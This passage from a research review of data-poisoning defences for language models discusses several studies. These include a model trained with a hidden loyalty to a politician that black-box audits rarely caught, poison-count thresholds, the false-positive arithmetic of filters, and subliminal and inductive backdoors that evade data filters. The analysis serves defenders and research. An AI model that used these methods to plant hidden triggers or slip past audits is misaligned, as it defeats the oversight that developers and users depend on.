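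Black-box audits, in which the auditor can only prompt the model and read its replies, almost never exposed the model's loyalty to a politician. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's reply for it. When the auditor didn't know who the politician was, every technique failed every time, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17 percent. Scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool, separated trained from untrained models only when the auditor knew both the politician and the kind of user, and even then not consistently.

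Reading the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, in three proportions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 records from each mix and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how concerning each record was as training data.

| Poison fraction | Records rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Poisoned records expected in the sample | Estimated true positive rate |
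|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.3 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 32% |

The paper reports precision, which falls from 71 to 60 to 33 percent, but not how many poisoned records the monitor missed. The last two columns estimate this. A sample of 100 from the first mix should contain about 12.5 poisoned records, and the monitor gave five of them, or about 40 percent, the top rating. Across the three samples, the monitor found nine of about 22, or 41 percent. A defender who also read the records rated 4 might find more.

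These counts are so small that one poisoned record among three top-rated ones is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 6 to 79 percent. The sample from the most diluted mix had a 4 percent chance of containing no poison. The monitor gave the top rating to exactly two clean records in every sample, so its false positive rate stayed near 2 percent while poisoned records became rarer. The drop in precision therefore doesn't show that the monitor got worse. At the same rates, if 1 percent of records were poisoned, about one in six top-rated records would be poisoned.

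Lamerton and Roger describe the monitoring as reliable. I would say, more cautiously, that when there are many blatantly poisoned examples, a small sample will probably contain some, and a language model will probably flag at least one.

One example is enough to recognize the poisoning in this case. An earlier post, also titled *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, calls the training data blatant and points out that a conversation in which an assistant gives practical advice on political violence has no innocent explanation. In the most diluted sample, the two false alarms were WildChat conversations with explicit content, which a reviewer could quickly tell apart from the poisoned ones.

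The monitor read each record by itself and had no reference data, so this was not a dataset diff. It succeeded because the responses were openly harmful. It would presumably give a waived taxi receipt for Harbour Street a rating of 1.

A comparison by association might do well on the same data. The politician's name alone would be a fairly weak clue because some of the refusals mention it too, but among users with violent intentions, the responses encourage those who support one politician and refuse those who support any other. The refusals that keep the loyalty hidden from testers therefore increase the contrast a defender would measure. The test would first need synthetic records in place of the WildChat ones, since otherwise the comparison could succeed just by distinguishing machine-written conversations from real ones.

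### Does a complex loyalty need more poisoned data?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad loyalty should need many more. A simple backdoor only has to link a pattern to an output, whereas a loyal model has to pursue someone's interests in situations the training data never covered. If that takes more poisoned records, a filter has more chances to catch one, and a few suspicious records are less worrying.

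The post also suggests that each record may look more suspicious, since the data has to identify the principal and present their interests favorably. It describes this as the weaker half of the argument, because other experiments have passed on preferences through seemingly unrelated data.

A commenter on the post also disagreed with the first half, arguing that a capable model has already learned who the major governments and companies are, what they want and how a loyal agent would behave. Training only has to connect a cue to that knowledge, which might not take much data. The commenter cited an experiment in which training on harmless biographical details, without a name, was enough to make a model answer as Adolf Hitler when given a certain cue. The post's author replied that knowing how to serve a principal is different from being disposed to do it, and that imitating a known figure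 is far easier than pursuing a goal strategically. Both agreed that somebody needs to run the experiment. *AI Integrity* (2026) also leaves open whether poisoned pretraining data can instil a sophisticated loyalty at all.

Lamerton and Roger's paper comes closest to a measurement. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed-trigger backdoor, in which one odd sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty reached 70 percent only after the full set of about 60,000. The ratio is more than 60 to one, but there are two reasons to distrust it.

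First, the fixed-trigger backdoor was not yet well hidden after about 1,000 examples. The model also produced the payload on 21 percent of prompts without the trigger, and this rate fell to 1 percent only by 16,000 examples. For a backdoor that rarely activates without its trigger, the ratio is closer to four to one. Second, nobody tested how little data would instil the loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger lowered the poison fraction, they added clean data and kept the model's exposure to poisoned records at about 48,000. The loyalty persisted, with activation rates between 55 and 65 percent, but we can't infer from this what 5,000 poisoned records would have done.

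Even if the argument is right, whether more poison means a stronger signature depends on the comparison. More poison does help a defender who reads random samples. The most diluted mix contains about 1.5 million training examples. At the monitor's estimated catch rate, reading 360 random records would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned conversation. If the same mix held only 900 poisoned records, equally easy to recognise, the defender would have to read nearly 19,000 records for the same chance.

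Counting word pairs catches the simple backdoor more easily than the loyalty. When a fixed sentence always comes with the same unusual reply, the pair can pass a strict statistical threshold after about seven records, so 900 are far more than enough. The loyalty has tens of thousands of records, but the users phrase their views differently and the model's advice varies with them. Its signature is a link between meanings, so finding it requires embeddings or named features.

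The argument also assumes that the loyalty must come from the training records. According to the post, an attacker could instead alter a system prompt or the written principles some developers use in training, and might then need little poisoned data. A comparison by records should therefore cover those documents too.

### Matching signatures to comparisons

Two tests from autumn 2026 show how a filter can fail by checking for the wrong kind of oddity. Furukawa and Oprea tried anomaly detectors, which did poorly, and a language model that checked each record for relevance, safety and privacy. The language model also had little success, because the 100 poisoned records looked like ordinary, relevant training examples among the 5,040 clean mathematics records.

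*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested filters that remove records that a model predicts poorly. The model predicted the poisoned records better than the clean ones. After two epochs of fine-tuning on the poisoned data, filtering by high loss gave an AUROC of 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on two others. An AUROC of zero means that every poisoned record had a lower loss than every clean record. Reversing the filter would therefore have separated them almost perfectly, and the paper suggests trying this. A defender who doesn't know the direction in advance can inspect the records with the highest and lowest losses, but this also flags harmless standard answers, which a model learns just as easily.

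The table matches each signature with the comparison that seems to suit it best.

| Signature | Suitable comparison | Has a test supported it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word or inserted sentence tied to one response | Counts of word pairs | Yes, for classifiers. He and colleagues caught every poisoned record, with up to 26.5% false positives |
| Varied prompts with the same one-word reply | Counts of word pairs, and of whole replies | No. Tan and colleagues proposed it, and the arithmetic is favourable |
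| New, narrow subject in the prompts | Embedding neighbours in the batch and the reference data | Partly. Draganov and colleagues caught 68% for a rare subject and 6 to 11% for a common one |
| Unusual style or sentence structure | Effect of small wording changes on a text's probability | Yes, for the prompt text. Peng and colleagues' method ignores whether the response changed |
| New link between two concepts | Pairs of sparse autoencoder features | Partly. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* recovered planted links, but the researchers knew what to look for |
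| Long, out-of-place addition to the response | Spread of each record's gradient | Yes. Zhao and colleagues caught every record in their main tests, always with the same added sentence |
| Openly harmful response | A language model reading single records | Partly. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found about four in ten, in very small samples |
| Poisoned responses that a model learns unusually well | Loss after training on the batch, checked at both ends | Partly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* found the separation while testing the opposite filter |
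| Changed answers on a familiar subject, such as Harbour Street | Responses compared with reference answers to similar prompts | Not on planted records. Bhalla and colleagues found unplanted oddities with a related method |
| Responses that change after a certain date | Records sorted by date, compared on each side of a cut-off | No |
| Responses that depend on the user's software | Association between responses and standing instructions | No |
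| Bias spread through ordinary answers | None known | No. Draganov and colleagues' filters caught 2 to 16% |

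## How many false alarms does it raise, and how is a flag settled?

Precision, the share of flagged records that are poisoned, depends on how rare the poisoned records are as well as on how good the test is. An attacker may need to poison very few records, in which case even a good test can flag mostly clean ones.

### How few poisoned records are enough?

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

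The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned records, increasing the clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, claims the result only for simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The study also didn't check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages of training.

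A more ambitious payload seems to need far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 percent of a pretraining corpus, about 500,000 documents, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The table gives the finished agents' attack success rates for a single attempt and for at least one success in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

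| Model size | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poison fraction for the largest model and the rare string. In these single runs, the rate of success within 32 attempts fell from 20.0 percent at the original fraction to 0.8 percent at a tenth of it. At 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4 percent.

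They conclude that filters need near-perfect recall (true positive rate). This follows if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but their own results suggest that lower recall would be enough against this attack. A filter that caught 90 percent of the poison would have lowered the poisoned fraction from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, where the backdoor hardly worked. The file-path trigger is much stronger, though, and they didn't test it at lower fractions.

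### Rare poison and common false alarms

Suppose a batch has a million records and 250 of them are poisoned. A test with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 225 poisoned records and about 10,000 clean ones, so only 2.2 percent of the flagged records are poisoned. In general, with a poison fraction $\varepsilon$, a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$,

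$$\text{precision} = \frac{\varepsilon T}{\varepsilon T + (1-\varepsilon)F}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.025 percent. A perfect true positive rate would raise precision to only 2.4 percent. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent instead would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to 69 percent. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate must be about $\varepsilon T$, or 0.0225 percent.

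Few of the methods tested so far come near that. The table applies some of their measured rates to the same batch.

| Test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 1% | 225 | 9,998 | 2.2% |
| Example with fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.01% | 225 | 100 | 69% |
| Embedding filter, turkey prompts | 68% | 1% | 170 | 9,998 | 1.7% |
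| Telltale, movie reviews | 99.4% | 0.17% | 249 | 1,700 | 13% |
| GradSentry, search-engine questions | 100% | 10.6% | 250 | 105,974 | 0.2% |

These figures may be optimistic, because the embedding filter and GradSentry faced much higher poison fractions in their tests.

The number of flags is weak evidence of whether a batch contains poison. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a clean batch of this size would produce about 10,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 100. The 225 poisoned records add only about two standard deviations, and an ordinary change in the mix of subjects could easily add more.

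Grouping the flagged records by shared association makes the workload manageable. If the 10,000 false alarms fall into 200 groups and the poisoned records form one more, a reviewer can read five records from each group, or about 1,000 records instead of 10,000. But a team that receives such a batch every week would still review more than 10,000 groups of false alarms a year, perhaps without finding one attack, and reviewers who never find anything tend to stop looking closely.

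A team can estimate the false positive rate by running the comparison on earlier batches that it has good reason to believe are clean. If 30,000 independent clean records produce no false alarm, the true rate is probably below 0.01 percent. To estimate the true positive rate, the team can add harmless records with an invented association to a copy of the batch and count how many the comparison flags. *AI Integrity* recommends a similar test, planting known bad samples, to check that nobody has sabotaged the filter.

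### When a filter misses one document in a thousand

The same report, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculates how accurate a filter would need to be for a very large model. It assumes that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total, are enough for a backdoor, and that a model with five trillion parameters trains on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removes 99.9 percent of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the data. If the filter removes 99 percent, the attacker needs 29 million tokens, or 0.000029 percent.

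The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a model almost 400 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes no false positives, which *AI Integrity* calls unrealistic. If every document has 1,150 tokens, the data contains about 87 billion documents. A false positive rate of 0.01 percent would then flag 8.7 million clean documents alongside about 250,000 poisoned ones, for a precision of about 3 percent.

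The percentages also understate how hard the attacker's task is. Planting 250,000 documents takes far more work than planting 250, and an attacker who doesn't know about the filter may not plant enough. If the attacker plants only 250, even a filter that catches 90 percent of them would leave 25, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The assumption that the filter misses documents independently fits a dataset diff least well, because a comparison by association tends to find a whole group or none of it. Once a reviewer has identified the trigger and payload in a few documents, software can retrieve every other document that contains both. If the defender's list of features doesn't include the trigger, the comparison may miss all 250,000 documents.

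### Why honest batches raise alarms

Most new associations come from ordinary changes in the data. If a team with only English data receives its first Polish questions, Polish greetings will be strongly associated with Polish closing phrases. A new product's name will be associated with the address of its support page, and a new template will tie one formatting instruction to one layout. Safety data can look especially suspicious because it contains many similar requests and refusals. Seven occurrences of an association can be enough to rule out coincidence, but not to establish that anyone meant harm.

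*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) measured how often ordinary training looks like poisoning. It studied models whose trigger is a whole kind of task, such as writing a short verse, and whose payload is a planted name, a planted sentence or any member of a chosen category. The method compares a model's responses before and after fine-tuning, so the earlier model stands in for the reference data. It flags a task if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60 percent of the responses.

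Without the comparison with the older model, the detector caught 107 of 108 poisoned models when given the task to examine, but it also flagged 96 of 430 tests on clean models. With the comparison, it flagged none of the 430 but caught only 64 of the poisoned models. Most of the models it missed had learned the backdoor badly, and it caught 49 of the 53 in which the payload appeared at least 60 percent of the time.

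Comparison with a reference doesn't prevent false alarms from wording that is new but harmless. One clean model had picked up the phrase "make sure" while learning to summarise dialogues, and another used the word "record" in almost every response to the task it had trained on. The full method flagged both because the wording was new, frequent and tied to one task, as a payload would be. Searching more tasks also raised more false alarms. The method flagged one of 30 clean models when it used a shortlist of three tasks per model, but 21 of the 30 when it examined all 141 tasks on the researchers' list.

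### Who wrote the records, and when?

A reviewer can dismiss many groups, such as the Polish greetings, after reading a few records. A reviewer can also recognize a response that encourages violence as harmful without using statistics. The Harbour Street records are harder to judge because "no receipt is needed" may be true, and the reviewer can't tell from the text.

The source and author of each record can help settle a flag. The new batch has 38 Harbour Street answers that waive the receipt. If they come from many writers, roughly in proportion to how much each one wrote, a real change of policy is a good explanation. If 36 of them come from one contractor who wrote 2 percent of the batch, tampering becomes more plausible, since you would expect fewer than one from that contractor. However, the contractor may handle all the questions from that branch. An attacker can also open several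 accounts, so answers from many apparent authors don't rule out tampering.

A legitimate change usually has a starting date. If Harbour Street stopped asking for receipts in March, the request should appear in answers from February but not in those from April. Waivers scattered through the previous year would count against an innocent explanation, as would a product name that appears before the product was announced.

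Someone outside the data team may know the ordinary explanation for a flag. The finance department, for example, can say whether the branch changed its rules. A good explanation should also account for more than the association that raised the flag. A real policy change would presumably appear in the company's written rules, and perhaps in answers about hotel bills as well as taxis.

These checks depend on what the developer has recorded. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping web addresses and timestamps for pretraining data, the name of the model that wrote each synthetic record, and a log of every change and filter applied to the data. The log matters because a faulty cleaning step can create an association that no author wrote. For example, a script that cuts off long answers might leave one group of questions with only the opening sentence of each answer. The records help only if the person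 who wrote the suspicious data couldn't also alter them.

### Training with and without the suspicious records

If the team has read a group of records and is still unsure what it would teach a model, it can train two small models to find out. One is trained on a sample of the batch that includes the group, and the other on the same sample with ordinary records in the group's place. The team then asks both models new questions, some with the suspected trigger and some without. For Harbour Street, the results might look like this.

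| Share of answers that waive the receipt | Questions about Harbour Street | Questions about other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the group | 92% | 5% |
| Model trained without the group | 6% | 5% |

The branch name raises the rate by 87 percentage points in the first model and by one point in the second. The 86-point difference is the part of the conditional behaviour that comes from the suspicious records. Questions with a similar name, such as Harbour Road, can show how precise the trigger is. Souly and colleagues used such near-triggers in their tests.

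Trial training shows what a model learns from a group of records, but not whether somebody planted the records. It's most useful when the records look harmless and their effect is hard to guess, as it often was for the researchers Ye and colleagues tested. Nobody seems to have measured how often trial training settles a real flag correctly, so the evidence for it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

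Those experiments suggest that a trial can take fairly little compute. If the number of poisoned records matters much more than the poison fraction, the team doesn't need to train on the whole batch. It could mix 250 suspicious records with a few thousand clean ones and expect roughly the effect they would have among a million. For pretraining data, it can resume from a saved checkpoint. Souly and colleagues did this with a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training, and again found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The suspicious records should be spread thinly across minibatches, because the model needed more of them when they made up a large part of each one. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of training steps in a row, however many records each step contains.

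A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Hu and colleagues' experiments show several ways a small trial could miss a real backdoor.

- The payload may not appear until the model has learned to hold a conversation. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models produced it on 2.9 percent of prompts after pretraining, but on 55.9 percent after clean fine-tuning in the agent's format, counting any success in 32 attempts.
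- Results vary from run to run. Three training runs of the same finished model, which differed only in their random starting conditions, gave success rates from 24.4 to 83.5 percent.
- Small models may learn the backdoor only faintly. At 0.6 billion parameters, the payload appeared in 0.7 percent of single attempts, so a tester would need about 430 attempts on different prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once.

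By contrast, a single appearance of such a specific payload is strong evidence. Clean models never produced the command, even with the trigger, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts without the trigger. A waived receipt is far less distinctive, so the team has to compare rates.

### Giving an auditor the trigger

The same test works on a finished model, but an auditor without the training data has to find the trigger first. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger in four steps.

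1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training records, trigger included.
2. Collect the strings that recur in this leaked text.
3. Rank pieces of those strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and push it away from the normal response.
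4. Put each of the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and compare the responses with those the model gives without it.

The scanner raised no false alarms on clean models. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. For the five fixed-reply models it missed, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

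A dataset diff could help with both failures because it takes candidate triggers directly from the training records. The auditor can take the phrase with the strongest trigger-response association straight to the fourth step. The phrase doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work, and in their smallest model a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The diff also suggests a payload, so the auditor has a better idea of what to measure. The scanner used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and an auditor who knows neither trigger nor payload may choose the wrong one.

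When a backdoor's trigger is a kind of task, a dataset diff can help identify which task to test. Sun and colleagues' method searches a list of 141 tasks for those on which fine-tuning has changed the model most, then examines the top three. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. If it had been given the right task every time, it would have detected 64. A diff would help more when the auditor's list is incomplete, since 100 of the 108 models passed as clean after the researchers removed the target task from the list. If the diff found an unusual group of requests for verse, for example, the auditor would add verse to the list.

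Trial training can also give auditors a clean fine-tuned model to use as a reference, which they usually lack, because one model is trained without the suspicious group. When Sun and colleagues' search compared only the models before and after fine-tuning, it put the right task in its top three for 73 of the 108 models. Searches that looked at internal activity and could also use clean fine-tuned models as a reference did so for all 108. But in three test pairs, one of these searches ranked the task just as high in a clean model that had trained on the same task with honest answers. The search located what was new in the model, and someone still had to inspect the responses for a payload.

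The test has to suit the kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues ran Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on 18 models whose backdoors were triggered by a task, and it flagged none of them because there was no trigger phrase to put in front of a question. Similarly, putting "Harbour Street" before a question about the weather would probably not set off the backdoor, so the tester has to ask about expenses at that branch.

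### Removing or rewriting the records

Removing a confirmed group is simple and discards little data, since 250 records are 0.025 percent of the batch of a million. He and colleagues found that an attack can survive the loss of most of its records, so before removing the group, the reviewer should look for every other record that shares the trigger or the payload.

If the team removed every record that a test flagged, a false positive rate of 1 percent would mean losing 10,000 clean records, mostly from new kinds of data. The team could discard much of its Polish data and still miss a tenth of the poison.

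Rewriting keeps the records but changes their wording to try to break the link between trigger and payload. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite every training record before fine-tuning, guided by similar examples retrieved from a trusted collection. Across five kinds of backdoor and four models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6 to 30.7 percent, or to 40.2 percent without the examples. The best defence that didn't change the training data, which filters the model's output as it writes, lowered it to 49.0 percent.

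In one experiment, rewriting with examples modestly lengthened the whole process, including training and testing, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote a clean instruction dataset and trained four models on it, and none scored lower on average across seven benchmarks. Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. After training on 5,000 records, 2 percent of them malicious, undefended models complied with 57 to 76 percent of harmful requests, compared with 26 to 35 percent for models trained on the rewritten records.

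Halloran and Bhatt didn't compare rewriting with removal. For a group that the team has confirmed, removal looks clearly better. It stopped the attacks completely in GradSentry's main tests, whereas backdoors still worked almost a third of the time after rewriting. Rewriting is better when detection fails, because it applies to records that nobody has flagged.

Rewriting may do little against a payload that looks harmless. The rewriting model is instructed to make records safe, and a waived receipt doesn't look unsafe. Retrieved examples might help if they included the branch's real policy, but examples about other branches could lead the model to "correct" a legitimate exception. A rewriting model can also introduce its own patterns into the data, as happened with Tülu 3's mathematics answers.

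A team could therefore remove the groups it has confirmed, keep those with a good explanation, and hold back or rewrite the ones it can't settle. It should keep the original text of anything it rewrites, because new wording can hide a repeated phrase from the next word count, and a model can still learn the backdoor from rewritten records, as Halloran and Bhatt's remaining 30.7 percent shows.

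## Which backdoors leave nothing for the comparison to find?

Reviewers can assess a suspicious record only after it has been flagged, and every comparison described so far relies on poisoned records differing from clean ones in a feature the defender measured. In several recent experiments, each training record would pass as legitimate, and the behaviour the model learns from them appears nowhere in their text.

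### Text with no visible link to the behaviour

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the purest case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl far more often than before, although no record mentioned any animal. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have since passed on capabilities and backdoors in the same way.

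The effect appears chiefly when teacher and student share a base, meaning that both started from the same trained weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it: one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let $f(\theta,x)$ be a model's output scores on input $x$, $\theta_0$ the shared base, and $\theta_0+\delta$ the teacher, with $\delta$ small. The teacher's output differs from the base's by about $J_x\delta$, where $J_x$ holds the rates at which the outputs change with the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its parameters change by $\eta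 J_x^\top J_x\delta$. The part of that change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

$$\delta^\top\big(\eta\, J_x^\top J_x\,\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative for any $x$, so choosing harmless subjects doesn't prevent the transfer. But it can be very small, and a student that starts from other weights has a different $J_x$, which removes the guarantee. In practice the student inherits the trait only sometimes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, one Qwen model and one Gemma model as models in which researchers have found the effect.

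Suppose the office-software company buys arithmetic exercises to improve its assistant's sums, and the supplier generated them with another fine-tuned copy of the same base model, one with a hidden bias toward a certain airline. Training on the exercises could pass that bias to the assistant. Counting words or clustering topics would not reveal it, because the exercises never mention the airline and cover no unusual subject. It would be more useful for the defender to find out which model wrote them.

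That question is less useful against the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, because its trait transfers between model families. Training on answers written by a Gemma model made GPT-4.1 favour a chosen target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The records were ordinary instructions with short answers, and the researchers had removed everything that openly referred to the target. They then tried eleven defences that work on the data alone, and none removed the poison reliably.

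The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked for a favourite, after five of these defences. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Word filter with a clean twin of the data | Judge told what to look for | Every answer reworded | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 68% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
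| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 84% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 57% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 34% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The word filter had ideal reference data, a set of answers to the same prompts from the same model without the bias. It still flagged only 4.3 to 5.4 percent of the poisoned records, about the same share as it would flag in clean data. The judge, a language model that knew the target and how the attack worked, flagged 1.4 to 5.8 percent. After filtering with activation clustering, spectral signatures and two similar methods, all applied to embeddings, the models still named their target 30 to 82 percent of the time. Both the word filter and the judge did catch every record in a standard backdoor dataset with a made-up trigger word.

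The paper calls the reductions from the judge and the rewording marginal. This seems too pessimistic for rewording, since the Reagan rate fell from 78 to 24 percent. But the UK rate rose, and with only 50 questions per model, differences of ten points may be due to chance.

There is slight evidence that reading many records together works better. In a discussion under *subliminal learning across models*, a forum post that preceded the paper, one of the researchers described showing Claude a dataset, telling it the data might be poisoned, and asking what the poison was. Claude got one of three right.

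The attack in *Phantom Transfer* has two limits that matter to a defender. First, it plants a preference, which the researchers measured mostly by asking the model for its favourites, and naming Reagan as a favourite president is very different from scheming on somebody's behalf. Second, its strength depends on the share of poisoned records, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 records worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, and the main experiments used fully poisoned data. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number matters instead. A few hundred Phantom Transfer records in a batch of a million would presumably do nothing, so the risk lies mainly in fine-tuning on one supplier's data.

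The researchers also made a conditional version, with half the records poisoned, in which mentioning Reagan made the models favour Catholicism. This version survived the informed judge and the rewording too. Asking the trained models direct questions exposed the unconditional preference every time, but it also raised suspicion about a clean model in 30 percent of cases. The same test did substantially worse on the conditional version. *Phantom Transfer* therefore recommends adding records of where data came from, audits of whole datasets, and audits of the trained model, including its internal activity.

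### Harmless records from which a model draws its own conclusion

In the second group of cases, the training text is related to the behaviour but doesn't contain the dangerous part, which the model produces by generalising. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) defines an inductive backdoor as one in which the model learns both the trigger and the payload this way, without seeing either in training. In the paper's example, the training records gave a model the benevolent goals of the protective machine in the later *Terminator* films. When told that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, the trained model adopted the goals of that film's killer.

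A dataset diff would show part of this. The records form a tight group about one character's aims, and a density score could well flag them as narrow targeting. But a reviewer who read them would find a machine that wants to protect people. 1984 and violence never appear together in the batch or the reference data, because the model links them through what it learned about the films in pretraining. Trial training would expose the backdoor only if the tester thought to ask about 1984.

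*Phantom Transfer* tested its filters on two datasets from the same paper. On the biographical details behind the Hitler experiment mentioned earlier, the word filter and the informed judge both caught every record with almost no false alarms. On the second dataset, about Israeli dishes, the judge caught every record and the word filter caught none. These results are encouraging about what a language model can recognise, but the judge had a description of the attack, which defenders usually lack.

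The problem is milder when the data contains some examples of a trigger but not the ones that will activate the backdoor in use. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studies coding models that insert security holes when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers kept five types of clue out of training, such as surrounding commits (saved changes to the code) written by bots. When given those clues, a model trained on a broad set of other clues wrote vulnerable code 97.6 percent of the time by one automated check and 66 percent by another. A model trained on a narrow set reached 18.5 percent. The broad set was also larger, so its variety may not fully explain the difference.

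Here a comparison by association has a pattern to find, because the training records pair signs of other agents with insecure code. A defender who finds one such pairing shouldn't assume that sign is the whole trigger. An auditor who tested only the signs in the data would miss other conditions that activate the backdoor.

Models don't always generalise so widely. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of one numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but their tests of 42 variations contradicted this and suggested a narrower rule. The breadth of a trigger is hard to guess from the records, so measuring it requires tests on a trained model.

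A judge reading training records normally decides whether each response is harmful. To improve on this, the screening prompt in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has the judge consider what would happen if a model trained on many similar records, and whether the record would contribute to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. This is closer to the defender's concern, but it still relies on the judge's ability to predict the effects of training, which even experts do poorly. In the Anthropic paper *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported that training data can pass a safety monitor similar to the company's own and still make a model misaligned.

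### Many small shifts in one direction

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation for hidden effects of this kind. It starts from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. Write $s$ for a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Then, approximately,

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x,y)\rangle$$

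Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers that depends only on the instructions, $\psi(x,y)$ is a list that depends only on the prompt and response, and the brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. The model is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is linear in each list. About 10,000 numbers per list capture much of the structure, far fewer than the number of texts a model could be given.

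Now take a behaviour that an instruction could produce, such as "you really love owls". The instruction changes the log-probability of a record by

$$w_s(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x) \approx \langle v_s, \psi(x,y)\rangle, \qquad v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no instruction. If $w_s$ is positive, the record is slightly more typical of a model with the behaviour than of one without it. Nearly every record has some small positive or negative value for nearly every behaviour, including records that have nothing to do with it.

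Fine-tuning makes all the responses more probable at once. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, adopt the working hypothesis that it does so mainly by moving the model's default $\phi(\varnothing)$ in the direction of the sum of all the $\psi(x_i,y_i)$, while the $\psi$ lists themselves barely change. What matters for the behaviour is then the total,

$$\Big\langle v_s, \sum_i \psi(x_i,y_i)\Big\rangle \approx \sum_i w_s(x_i,y_i)$$

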